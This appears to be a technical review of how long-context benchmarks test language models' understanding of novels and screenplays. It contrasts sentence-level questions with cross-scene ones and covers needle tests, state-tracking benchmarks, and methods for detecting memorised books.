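# Testing whether language models understand long stories: questions that span scenes

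## What a question that spans scenes asks of a reader

Tests of long-story understanding measure how well a language model can answer questions about a long narrative, such as a novel or screenplay. Some questions can be answered from a single sentence. Others depend on several parts of the story, which may be hundreds of pages apart, and a model that does well on the first kind can still do badly on the second. An overall score can combine both kinds, so anyone who builds such a test or relies on its results needs to know what each kind requires of a reader.

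### Basic terms

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a novel of 90,000 words is roughly 120,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. A book that exceeds the window has to be read in pieces or cut. Compact models that run on a user's own machine still face this problem. *ClueWeaver* (2026), which presents a question-answering system for such models, describes how a small window can cut off evidence and separate clues that belong together. A large window removes that obstacle, but *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) cites several studies in which performance fell sharply on tasks that combine widely scattered information, even when the whole text fitted.

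A scene is a stretch of story with one time, one place and one set of characters, and a new scene begins when any of these changes. Scenes are a better unit than chapters for counting evidence because they are more even in size. The author has already marked the chapters, but Ou and Lapata point out that a chapter break may depend more on length or pacing than on the plot, and that a chapter may contain several storylines in one novel and cover very little in another.

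A reader can answer a sentence-level question from one or two sentences of the text, while a cross-scene question requires combining evidence from two or more scenes. Evidence scope is how much of the text a reader needs to answer a question, whether a sentence, a passage or the whole book. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), a classification of fifty narrative tasks, uses a related scale with the levels local, meso and global, where meso covers judgements about sequences in time, such as duration or suspense. Scope is separate from distance, since two scenes that together answer a question may be consecutive or four hundred pages apart.

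Story order is the order in which events happen in the story, and telling order is the order in which the text reports them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces this distinction from Aristotle to the Russian formalists, who called the chronological events the fabula and their presentation the sujet. English-speaking theorists usually call them story and discourse.

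### One story and four questions

In scene 1 of an invented story, Mara hides a letter in the piano, and Tom sees her do it. In scene 9, Ines moves the letter to the desk while Tom is away. In scene 14, the narrator reveals that Ines wrote the letter five years earlier. In scene 20, Tom opens the piano in front of guests, finds it empty and accuses Mara. The other scenes are about other things.

| Question | Answer | Scenes needed |
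|---|---|---|
| Where did Mara hide the letter? | In the piano | 1 |
| Where does Tom think the letter is when the guests arrive? | In the piano | 1 and 9 |
| Why does Tom accuse Mara? | He saw her hide the letter in the piano, does not know that Ines moved it, and finds the piano empty | 1, 9 and 20 |
| Which came first, the writing of the letter or the hiding of it? | The writing | 1 and 14 |

The question about Mara's hiding place is a sentence-level question. The other three are cross-scene questions, about a belief, a cause and the order of events.

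The belief question depends on scene 1, which shows how Tom learned the hiding place, and scene 9, in which the letter is moved without his seeing it. The reader also has to notice that nobody tells Tom about the move before the guests arrive. His walk to the piano in scene 20 confirms the answer.

The answer to the cause question depends on which scenes the reader has. From scene 20 alone, the reader learns that the piano was empty but finds no reason to blame Mara. Scenes 1 and 20 together give Tom's reason. A reader with only those two scenes would probably agree with him that Mara took the letter, but scene 9 shows that he is wrong.

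In the order question, the book tells of the hiding first, then the moving, the writing and the accusation. The events happened in that order, except that the writing came first, and the book doesn't report it until late, in scene 14.

A model can answer two of these questions without using all the scenes listed in the table. The belief question has the same answer as the sentence-level question, so a model that finds scene 1 and looks no further will get it right. The order question hardly needs the book, because nobody can hide a letter that does not yet exist. A correct answer is therefore poor proof that the model used the listed scenes, and test makers have to check by experiment how much text a question requires. For the belief question, it would help to also ask where the letter actually is when the guests arrive, because only a reader who keeps Tom's belief apart from the facts will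 answer "the piano" to one and "the desk" to the other.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The most visible difference is that the evidence for a cross-scene question is scattered. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects retrieval systems, which pick out excerpts of a text and give the model only those. When asked a why-question, such a system may find the scene in which a character makes a decision but miss the earlier exchange that motivated it. In the letter story, it would return scene 20 and leave out scene 1. A needle-in-a-haystack test, which asks the model to find one planted sentence in a long unrelated text, doesn't require it to combine evidence from separate passages.

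Later scenes also change what earlier ones establish. "The letter is in the piano" is true after scene 1 and false after scene 9. "Tom believes that the letter is in the piano" stays true after scene 1 until he lifts the lid. A reader has to remember both statements and when each is true. Tian and colleagues make a related point, that a passage can play different parts for different questions. Scene 1 is the basis for answering a question about Tom's belief, but it is a tempting distractor for a question about where the letter is now, because it describes the hiding of the letter most directly.

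A reader must also work out answers that the text never states. No sentence in the story says that Tom thinks the letter is in the piano, or that he accuses Mara because he saw her hide it. This is normal in fiction. Ou and Lapata contrast novels with technical writing, where headings and similar devices make the structure explicit. A novel dramatises events without commentary, and hundreds of pages may separate a motive from the act it leads to, with no word such as "because" to connect them.

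Readers are also less likely to agree on answers that the story doesn't state. Hamilton and colleagues class the order of events as deterministic (one answer is right) and motivation and causality as perspectival (readers may defensibly differ). Their survey of 78 benchmarks found a strong preference for questions with a single answer. Test makers who want clean scoring have a reason to avoid asking why things happen in a story, even though such questions are central to understanding it. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that existing benchmarks cover only about 27% of their fifty tasks well, and they found almost nothing on narrative events.

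Finally, a question may share no useful words with its evidence. In "Why does Tom accuse Mara?", the verb leads to scene 20. Scene 9, which shows that the accusation is false, shares only Tom's name with the question, and in a novel that name would appear on most pages. The prose of scene 9 might not even contain the word "letter" if Ines slides an envelope under the blotter. Ou and Lapata cite earlier work in which the accuracy of long-context models varied with this overlap in wording, the length of the input and the position of the evidence. A sentence-level question can also lack overlap if its author rewords it. The problem is harder to avoid with cross-scene questions, because a question that named every scene it depended on would give away most of the answer.

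### Reading as building a model of the situation

Psychologists had an account of this kind of reading well before language models existed. Until the early 1980s, most of them thought readers understood a text by building a mental record of the text itself. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, shifted attention to what the text describes. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews the next fifteen years of research. In the account it describes, a reader builds a situation model, an integrated mental representation of the state of affairs in the story. This model contains both what the text states and what the reader infers from it.

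An experiment published by Bransford, Barclay and Franks in 1972 shows the difference between the two kinds of record. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. In a later memory test, many wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Others heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made the corresponding mistake, even though the change of pronoun was the same. People had remembered the situation but not the exact words. When the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same situation.

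According to Zwaan and Radvansky, readers form a small model of each event as they read it, then link it to a larger model of the story so far. The links run along five dimensions: time, space, cause, the characters' goals, and the people and objects involved. After scene 1 of the letter story, the larger model includes Mara, Tom, the letter, its place in the piano, and the fact that Tom saw it go there. Scene 9 changes the letter's place but not what Tom knows. Scene 14 adds an event from before the story begins and ties Ines to the letter in a new way, which may make a reader reconsider why she moved it. Scene 20 connects to scene 1 through what Tom remembers. Answering each of the three cross-scene questions requires a different part of the larger model.

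Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, propose that readers search after meaning. They try to reach an interpretation that serves their own goals, is coherent both between sentences and across the whole text, and explains why the text mentions the events it does. There is good evidence that readers check new sentences against distant ones. Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997), in *Discourse Comprehension*, report that readers slow down when a character eats a hamburger long after the text has described that character as a vegetarian, even if no neighbouring sentence reminds them of it. They add that readers do less of this checking when they lack motivation or have little working memory to spare.

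Zwaan and Radvansky find strong evidence that readers keep track of four of the five dimensions without prompting: time, cause, goals and characters. They find no strong evidence that readers do so for space, although readers can when asked. People who answer questions about a novel for a human baseline may therefore do worse when asked where an object is than when asked why someone made an accusation. Readers also expect events to be told in the order in which they happened, and scene 14 departs from that order. The same review cites experiments in which such departures led to fewer correct answers, poorer recall of the chronology and slower reading.

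Researchers still use the account, and *From Words to Worlds*, a review of a further twenty-five years of work, describes how they have extended it to film, comics and everyday events. They still disagree about what happens when the scene changes. A reader may revise only the dimension that has changed, or may reset the whole model when one event ends and another begins. *Construction or updating?* sets out both positions.

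### Why this should be a separate skill

If the account is right, a person can process every word of a text and still lack the model needed to answer questions that span scenes. An experiment by Singer and Halldorson, which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, comes close to showing this directly. People read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill, and that he phoned the dentist. They then had to say whether dentists require appointments. Ordinary readers answered faster after the version about health, a sign that they had worked out why Terry was calling. Readers told to proofread showed no such difference, which suggests they had read the same sentences without inferring his motive.

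Memory for the text and understanding of the situation depend on more than one ability, since one can improve while the other gets worse. Graesser and colleagues describe a study by McNamara and others in which students read about how the heart works, some in a version with added headings and connecting phrases. Among students who already knew a good deal about the heart, this version slightly improved recall of the text but lowered performance on questions that required reasoning about the heart.

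Readers can answer a simple comprehension question correctly without understanding how the events in a text are connected. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, gives the example of a high jumper who injures his neck. A reader who knows nothing about the sport can correctly answer that he did it by jumping over a bar. A reader who has watched high jumping would give the same answer, but also knows that jumpers go over backwards and can land on their necks, and so understands how the jump caused the injury.

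All this predicts that scores on sentence-level and cross-scene questions will diverge, and that a high score on the first is weak evidence about the second. The prediction applies only partly to language models, because the evidence comes from studies of people. Much of it also relies on texts of a few sentences written by experimenters, which Graesser and colleagues call "textoids" and treat with some suspicion. The evidence does not show that a language model builds a situation model, or that it would have to. The analysis of the task is more secure, because no single place in the letter story explains why Tom's accusation is false, and this is true for any reader, human or model.

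People and language models may also fail in opposite ways. Readers normally forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after reading it, while their memory of the situation fades very slowly. Someone who finished the letter story a month ago may well remember that Tom blamed the wrong person but not that the hiding place was a piano. A model with the full text in its context window still has the exact sentence about the piano, but it may not be able to work out that Tom was wrong.

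## What tests of finding a sentence measure, and what they miss

With the whole letter story in its context window, a model still has to find the sentence about the piano. Needle-in-a-haystack tests measure this ability. They became a popular way to check whether a long context window works, so a high "long-context" score often comes from one of these tests or their successors.

### How a needle test works

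The tester takes a long filler text, often a set of essays, and writes one unrelated sentence. In the benchmark RULER, the sentence ties an arbitrary number to an arbitrary word: "One of the special magic numbers for silver is: 5570834." The tester cuts the filler to a chosen length, say 64,000 tokens, and inserts the sentence at a chosen depth, say a quarter of the way in. After the text, the tester asks for the special magic number for silver. A short program searches the model's reply for 5570834 and gives one point if it finds it.

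The tester repeats this over a grid of lengths and depths. Ten lengths and ten depths make a hundred cells, and testing five different needles in each cell takes five hundred runs. A coloured chart usually shows where the model starts to miss. Because the number is random, the model can't know it beforehand and would almost never guess all seven digits correctly.

### Harder needles

In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues published RULER, which expanded the single test into a set of tests. In *HELM Long Context*, which introduces a Stanford leaderboard, Mai and Attia count 13 RULER tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering.

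In RULER's retrieval tasks, the filler holds several needles. The model has to return either the right number, with the others acting as decoys, or every number that belongs to one word. In the tracing task, one line gives a variable X1 a value, a distant line sets X2 equal to X1, another sets X3 equal to X2, and the model has to list every variable with that value. In the aggregation tasks, the model has to name, for example, the most frequent words in a very long list. The question-answering tasks use questions from SQuAD, where one passage is enough, and HotPotQA, where the model must combine passages. RULER buries the relevant passages among others from the same collection and adds more of these distractors to make the input longer.

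Tracing and HotPotQA therefore require a model to combine evidence from separate places. But in tracing, every link is explicit: the line about X3 names X2, so the model can search for X2 next. In the letter story, nothing in scene 20 explicitly points to scene 9. Aggregation has the widest possible evidence scope, because the answer depends on every word, but it requires no understanding. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the novel-based test NoCha, raises a similar objection to questions that ask how many times a character did something. These questions draw on many pages but don't require the reader to infer anything.

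NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the shared wording between question and needle. A planted sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The envelope under the blotter presents the same difficulty, because the prose never uses the word "letter". But there the reader has to make the connection from something learned in the story, rather than from a fact about the world as in NoLiMa.

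In MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution), the needles are nearly identical. Mai and Attia use the version that OpenAI released. The model receives a long synthetic conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing, and several of the requests are the same, such as a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of these pieces, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a random string of characters in front. Topic and style don't identify the right poem, so the model has to keep track of which one came second. MRCR therefore tests telling order in its simplest form, but it doesn't test story order, because the poems report no connected events.

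In MRCR, a reply without the required string scores zero. Otherwise, a standard Python routine compares the reply with the correct text and returns twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both. Two different poems about tapirs will share some stretches of text, so a model that returns the wrong poem still gets partial credit, and an average score of 0.3 doesn't mean that it found the right poem 30% of the time.

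*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adds a variation in which the needle may be missing. In the ordinary test, a model can return whatever looks most like an answer. If there may be no needle, it also has to judge whether the best match is good enough.

### What these tests do well

In a test of finding a sentence, the tester knows exactly where the evidence is and how much text surrounds it, and can change one without changing the other. In a novel, the author has already fixed where the evidence is, so a tester who wants it 50,000 tokens earlier has to find a different question.

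New test items take almost no effort to make, however long the text is. Kim and colleagues extended RULER to 26 languages, starting from English instructions for seven tasks. Writing questions about novels in those languages would require people who had read novels in each one. The answers, such as the number for silver, are also beyond dispute, whereas readers may reasonably disagree about why Ines moved the letter.

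Failure on a needle test is informative because a model that can't find one sentence about the piano can't combine it with another scene. Success is much less informative, because it shows only that the model can find the sentence, which is one precondition for combining it with another scene.

### What a planted sentence leaves out

Karpinska and colleagues list three limits of needle tests: the needle's length and complexity restrict the scope of the evidence, the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and the artificial task represents real uses poorly. They add that RULER's filler may match the needle's topic but is still not a continuous, logically connected text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), who built the *LongBench Pro* benchmark from naturally occurring documents, also object that synthetic tasks underrepresent real complexity.

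A sentence about a magic number stands out in a book of essays, but scene 9 of the letter story resembles many other scenes in which someone crosses a room and puts something down. A tester could plant a sentence that fits the story, but would then have to read the book to make sure that nothing else in it contradicts the sentence, so the test would no longer be quick to prepare.

A needle's meaning also stays the same throughout the text. In the letter story, scene 9 makes an earlier sentence false, and scene 14 changes how the reader understands one. No later sentence can do either in a plain needle test, so the number for silver is the same on the last page as when the tester planted it.

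### The 2024 comparison between needles and novels

Karpinska and colleagues compare published RULER results with their own results on NoCha, in which a model reads a whole novel and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a minimal pair correctly. The table gives percentages. The needle and RULER scores are for inputs of 128,000 tokens, and a dash means the comparison has no figure.

| Model | Plain needle | RULER needle suite | All of RULER | NoCha pairs |
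|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 94.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100.0 | 89.6 | 81.2 | 40.2 |
| Command R | 98.0 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 19.6 |
| Command R+ | – | – | 63.1 | 17.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | – | 43.3 | 9.3 |

GPT-4-Turbo found the plain needle every time, averaged 89.6% over eight needle variants, and got 248 of 617 pairs of claims (40.2%) right. All five models are long out of date, but the comparison is still a clear warning against reading a needle score as a measure of comprehension. The drop from 100% to 40.2% doesn't measure how much reasoning across scenes lowers a model's score, because too much else changes between the tests.

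In a needle test the model copies out a string, while in NoCha it judges whether a claim is true. Guessing scores almost nothing on the needle test but 25% on NoCha, since a coin flip gets both claims in a pair right a quarter of the time. Requiring both answers to be right also lowers NoCha scores. A model that judged each claim independently and was right 63% of the time would get both right only about 40% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, though. A model that calls every claim true is right about half the claims but scores zero on pairs, and this kind of bias could explain how Command R did worse than guessing.

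The two GPT-4-Turbo figures also come from different versions of the model. But text length can't explain the gap between them, because Karpinska and colleagues gave each model only books that fit its context window. GPT-4-Turbo's novels were therefore no longer than the needle texts, and often shorter.

The best evidence that models struggle with more than combining scenes comes from NoCha. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs of claims that can be settled from one or two sentences, and 41.6% on pairs that need the whole book. Most of the gap between the whole-book score and a perfect needle score is therefore present even when a question doesn't span scenes, because judging a reworded claim against real fiction is already much harder than finding the magic number in a needle test.

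The five models in the table rank in the same order on the full RULER benchmark as on NoCha. RULER was a better guide to the models' ranking on NoCha than to their scores, though five is a small sample and stronger models tend to do better at most tasks.

To isolate cross-scene reasoning, a test needs two sets of questions that differ in how widely their evidence is spread and in as little else as possible. LongBench Pro partly does this. Chen and colleagues label each task by whether it needs evidence from distant parts of the input or mainly from one part, and they include one question-answering task of each kind, both scored with the same metric. But each task has only 60 items, and the two tasks use different questions and documents.

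### StateBench: values that change through a document

*StateBench* (November 2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives up novels for tighter control. It tests how well models keep track of things that change over a long document. Its announcement gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife just before a murder, so the reader has to know who now holds it. Ai2 then separates problems in which finding the latest update is enough from harder ones. *LEAPS* (2026), another benchmark for changing information, defines state tracking as computing the final state from an initial state and a series of changes, which fits the harder problems.

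In the benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026), each document contains 2 to 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 updates, and the question is what value each variable has at the end. One of the six text formats has people moving between rooms. In an example of the hardest kind, Alice enters the canteen and Carol is in the studio. Taylor moves to Alice's current location, Alice moves to Carol's, and Carol then moves to Taylor's. Carol ends up in the canteen, but the last line about her gives her location only as Taylor's. Working out which room that is requires tracing Taylor's last move back to Alice, who was in the canteen at the time, and the line that places Alice there doesn't mention Carol.

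Petty and colleagues derive the three easier tiers from the hardest one. For the overwriting tier, they replace Carol's last move with its result, so Carol simply enters the canteen. The number of variables, the number of distinct values and the positions of the updates stay the same. The comparison between needles and novels lacks this control. The table below uses simplified examples for self-reference and swapping.

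| Tier | Example | What settles the answer | Updates that matter (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | Alice enters the basement and stays there | Any line about Alice | 8% |
| Overwriting | Alice enters the basement, later the canteen | The last line about Alice | 8% |
| Self-reference | Alice goes up two floors, later down one | All lines since Alice's floor was last stated | 76% |
| Swapping | Alice and Bob change places | Lines about Alice and about the people Alice changed places with | 75% |

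The last column shows what Petty and colleagues call sensitivity, the share of steps at which a different value could change the final result. It is similar to evidence scope, except that it is computed, whereas people have to judge how much of a novel's text a question needs.

The algebra behind the tiers explains the jump from 8% to 76%. Petty and colleagues treat each update as an operation and the document as the product of its operations. If x and y both set a value outright, then xy = y, because y erases whatever x did, and a model can skip to the last update. For a swap s, ss = 1, because doing it twice restores the starting position. A swap erases nothing, so a model that misses a single one can get the wrong answer however carefully it reads the rest.

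Petty and colleagues tested four commercial models that were current in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on set-once and overwriting problems, but they fell to chance on self-reference and swapping once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance was close to zero because the models had to write out the final state rather than pick it from a list. Two open models with 7 billion parameters reached about 90% on overwriting but stayed at chance on swapping at every length.

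*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* offers a possible explanation. The researchers found no running record of the situation in the models they examined. The models instead retrieved and combined the relevant information at the end, once the question was clear. This works well when the last update decides the answer, but gets harder when the model would have to retrieve most of the document and apply it in order.

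Small models scored almost perfectly on set-once problems in RULER's wording, but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. Part of a good needle score may therefore come from familiarity with how needle tests are written.

It is uncertain how far this applies to novels. The median StateBench document has 49 updates in roughly 1,200 tokens, so a 10,000-token document probably contains several hundred. A letter in a novel rarely moves that often. StateBench's fixed wording also makes each change trivial to recognise. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple text-matching rule, combined with a program that carried out the swaps, solved all 15 of its own test documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 events. No such rule could handle the letter story, where the letter moves only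 once and the difficulty is noticing the move, who saw it and what it meant. A model could therefore fail StateBench's hardest tier and still follow the plot of a novel, or pass that tier and miss the move in the letter story.

### Which of these tests still separate models

The plain needle test was already close to its ceiling in 2024, when Command R scored 98% on it. In July 2026, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) described many long-context tests, including newer ones with several reasoning steps, as either saturated or lacking robustness. The StateBench results suggest that RULER-style retrieval is also too easy for the commercial models, which readily found a value even when the document had replaced it several times. A near-perfect needle score therefore adds little to what we know about a leading model of late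 2026, while a low score is a reason to check the test first, for instance whether the software cut off part of the input.

On tests where models still have room to improve, the settings matter as much as the score. An MRCR result means little without the length of the conversation and the number of identical requests in it. A large context window doesn't replace this information. Chen and colleagues tested 46 models on natural documents and found that the length a model could use well was typically shorter than the length its developer claimed.

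The HELM Long Context leaderboard combines scores from five tasks: RULER's versions of SQuAD and HotPotQA, MRCR, multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels, and summaries of novels. Mai and Attia looked for tasks that were difficult and, in many cases, not yet saturated, and they left out the plain needle test. They tested ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens but capped the inputs at 128,000. They counted words separated by spaces, so the cap is closer to 170,000 tokens in the usual sense. The results therefore do not show how models perform over most of a million-token window. Each task has 100 items, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about ten points either way. Only one of the five tasks asks questions about a plot, so its separate result is more useful than the average for judging how a model handles stories.

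## Choosing stories the model cannot answer from memory

A model may well know how a famous novel ends before it reads the text, whereas it cannot know the magic number for silver. Its training data may have included the novel, and probably also reviews, study guides and plot summaries. A model that answers from memory gets the same credit as one that worked out the answer from the text.

A model may be able to answer a cross-scene question from memory if it has seen a summary that already combines the scenes. In *Othello*, Iago takes several scenes to persuade Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, so a reader has to combine those scenes to explain why Othello kills her, but a short summary gives the reason in one sentence. Summaries are more likely to leave out small details. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) suggest in *NovelQA* that models overlook minor characters and events partly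 because films, reviews and fan works leave them out. A question about a trivial detail can therefore be a better check that the model read the text than a question about the main plot.

### Finding out whether a model knows a story

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an extreme case of memorisation. Given a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

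Memorised books can also affect a model's answers about other books, so choosing a little-known story does not entirely rule out the influence of famous ones. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 by having them fill in a character's name missing from a passage. Their wrong answers were names from books they had memorised about 1.35 times as often as names from books they had not.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, describes five probes for screening stories before use.

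| Probe | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The name of the work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one character's name masked | The name |
| Continuation | A 60-word stretch of text | The exact words that follow |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | The ending |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story |

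The researchers ran all five probes on each of six models and kept a story only if no probe showed evidence that a model remembered the text. They checked every positive result by hand, and all were false positives. Some names were easy to guess, and short-drama scripts repeat the same header at every scene, which makes their wording predictable. The researchers also did not count an ending that follows genre conventions as a sign of memory.

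The continuation probe detects only memory of the exact wording, while the ending probe can also detect knowledge that came only from a summary. Even if all five probes find no sign of memory, the model may still remember the story in ways these prompts didn't draw out.

### Reading a closed-book run

In a closed-book run, the tester asks the test's questions without supplying the text. NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels. Sixty-five of the novels are in the public domain, and they account for 71% of the questions. Because the novels are well known, Wang and colleagues thought it inevitable that models had been trained on them, so they ran the test again with only the title of each book instead of its text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

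| Model | Four options, no text | Four options, with text | Free answer, no text | Free answer, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7b | 33.6 | 43.5 | 14.1 | 30.9 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20b | 33.1 | 49.2 | 15.5 | 32.4 |

Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on free answers. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 71.8% with the books and 60.9% without them, so most of its score did not depend on reading them. On the free answers, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 scored almost the same when they had the text. But the text added nearly 24 points to Claude 2.1's score and fewer than 13 to GPT-4's, so GPT-4 relied more on memory.

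Part of that difference may come from the size of the context windows. The average novel in NovelQA is longer than 200,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues cut off the end of any novel that did not fit. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens and Claude 2.1 200,000, so GPT-4 received less of the longer novels. When the evidence lay beyond the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 got 32.0% of free answers right, slightly less than its closed-book score on the whole test. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but the supplied text may have helped very little with questions about later parts of the novels.

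The gap between the two scores is also a net figure. GPT-4's gain of 10.9 points on the four-option questions could mean that the text changed 10.9% of its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or that it changed 20.9% from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The totals show only that GPT-4 got right at least 28% of the questions it had missed without the text (10.9 divided by the 39.1% it missed), when guessing again at random would get 25% of them right. To find out how much the text helped, a tester has to compare the two runs question by question and report the full-context score separately for the questions the model missed closed-book.

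A model can answer a closed-book question correctly without remembering the story. It could answer the order question about the letter story by logic alone. Answer options can also hint at the right choice. *LFED* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2024) tested several models on 1,304 four-option questions about 95 novels, and ChatGPT scored 57.08%. The paper presents this as a result about understanding fiction, but it never gave the models the novels, so the whole test was closed-book. One question asks what message the mystery novel *White Night Walk* conveys, and someone who had never read the book might well choose the option "darkness of human nature".

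A closed-book run can also underestimate how much of a book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 reproduced the rest of the Harry Potter book only after receiving its opening, and a question alone might not have been enough. When a model receives part of a novel, as in NovelQA's shortened texts, that part may help it recall the rest.

Test makers can use closed-book runs to remove weak questions. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, tested three models on 1,604 questions without the documents and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly. A later closed-book score from the same three models would be misleadingly low, because the questions most of them could answer are gone. A fair check needs a different model, and a newer one may know answers that the first three did not. Scores also depend on the instructions. RECON's models could abstain if they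 weren't confident, while Wang and colleagues told theirs to try their best, which encourages guessing.

### Recent books

A model can't have memorised a book published after its developer finished collecting the training data, so Karpinska and colleagues built NoCha almost entirely from novels published in 2023 and 2024. This protection is temporary because developers train new models on newer text. The training data for a model released in late 2026 could include NoCha's books.

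*Infini-gram mini* (2025) documents the same ageing in short test questions. It searched large text collections for problems from AIME-2024, a mathematics competition. None appeared in two older collections, but 10% appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. A novel may age faster than a set of mathematics problems because readers publish reviews and plot summaries, which can give away answers even if the novel itself never enters the training data.

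Copyright makes recent books harder to use. Karpinska and colleagues can't publish the novels, and they also withhold most of the claims so that developers won't train on them. Other researchers must rely on the team to test new models and keep adding new books, and scores on the new books aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones. Copyright restrictions are probably also why Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemini Flash 1.5 gave no verdict in about 48% of cases.

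Only a sample of NoCha is public, and it covers classic novels, which models are likely to know best. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o judged 80.2% of the sample's claims correctly without seeing any of the novels' text, where guessing would score 50%. A model's score on this sample is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads.

### Changing the names

Another remedy is to keep the old novels and disguise them. For *∞BENCH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had annotators replace the names of main characters and other prominent entities with unrelated ones, both in the novels and in the questions and answers. They called the results "fake novels". The method takes little work and can be used on books that are free to share.

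Changing the names did not disguise the novels very well. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from them, it identified the original books and the names that had changed. This is not surprising, since plot details, such as an orphan leaving a cupboard under the stairs for a school of magic, can identify a book even when the names are different.

Yu and colleagues later gave GPT-4o about a hundred of the benchmark's four-option questions without the text, and it answered 77% correctly. In the original experiment, GPT-4 scored 67.3% with the text, although Zhang and colleagues had cut the middle out of novels that were too long for it. The models and the sets of questions differ, and GPT-4o may have guessed some answers from the options, but a high score on these questions still does not show that a model has read the text it was given.

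*STAGE* (2026), a benchmark of 151 film screenplays, keeps an original and a renamed version of each text so that testers can measure how much the names affect a model's answers. It lists every name specific to a film, assigns each one a replacement, and applies the changes to the script, the questions and the reference answers. Everything else, including scene order, stays the same. Replacing every name takes more work than replacing a few main ones, because a character may also appear under a nickname, a surname or a title.

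If a model does worse on the renamed version, the original names probably helped it. If it scores the same, it may not have relied on memory, or it may have recognised the film anyway. In STAGE, changing the names had small and uncertain effects, which fits either explanation, while removing the script lowered accuracy by 41.7 to 51.6 points. A tester can learn more by also asking the renamed questions closed-book, without the script. A model that still answers well is either recognising the story from the wording of the questions or guessing from clues in them.

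### PRELUDE: new claims about old books

PRELUDE uses familiar novels with the names unchanged, but asks about events that no novel or summary describes. The model receives a short invented account of something a character did before the book begins, and has to decide whether it is consistent with the book. Because the account is invented, even a model that remembers the whole plot can't have memorised the answer.

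Yu and colleagues made the items by asking DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to invent backgrounds for 40 characters from 13 books without contradicting the original stories. The models often contradicted them anyway. Four annotators then labelled the 795 resulting items, spending about ten minutes on each. Each annotator worked on books they had read several times.

| Label | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
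| Contradiction, local | A detail in the book directly rules out the prequel | 94 |
| Contradiction, global | The prequel makes part of the plot or the character's motives unreasonable, or clashes with the book's tone or style | 267 |
| Consistent, core | The prequel fills in a missing detail | 270 |
| Consistent, irrelevant | The prequel is a side story with little bearing on the plot | 164 |

In one prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa and studies an ancient Indian medical text, which becomes the basis of his later expertise in poisons. The annotators labelled this a global contradiction because Faria never shows such expertise in the book and does not speak Hindi. No single sentence shows the contradiction, so a reader has to know what Faria does and doesn't do throughout the story.

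Without further rules, a determined reader could explain away almost any contradiction. Yu and colleagues noticed annotators inventing events between the prequel and the book to reconcile the two, so they ruled that the book's story follows immediately after the prequel. Annotators also had to ignore film adaptations and historical sources, and to treat what characters say as true unless the book later exposes it as a lie.

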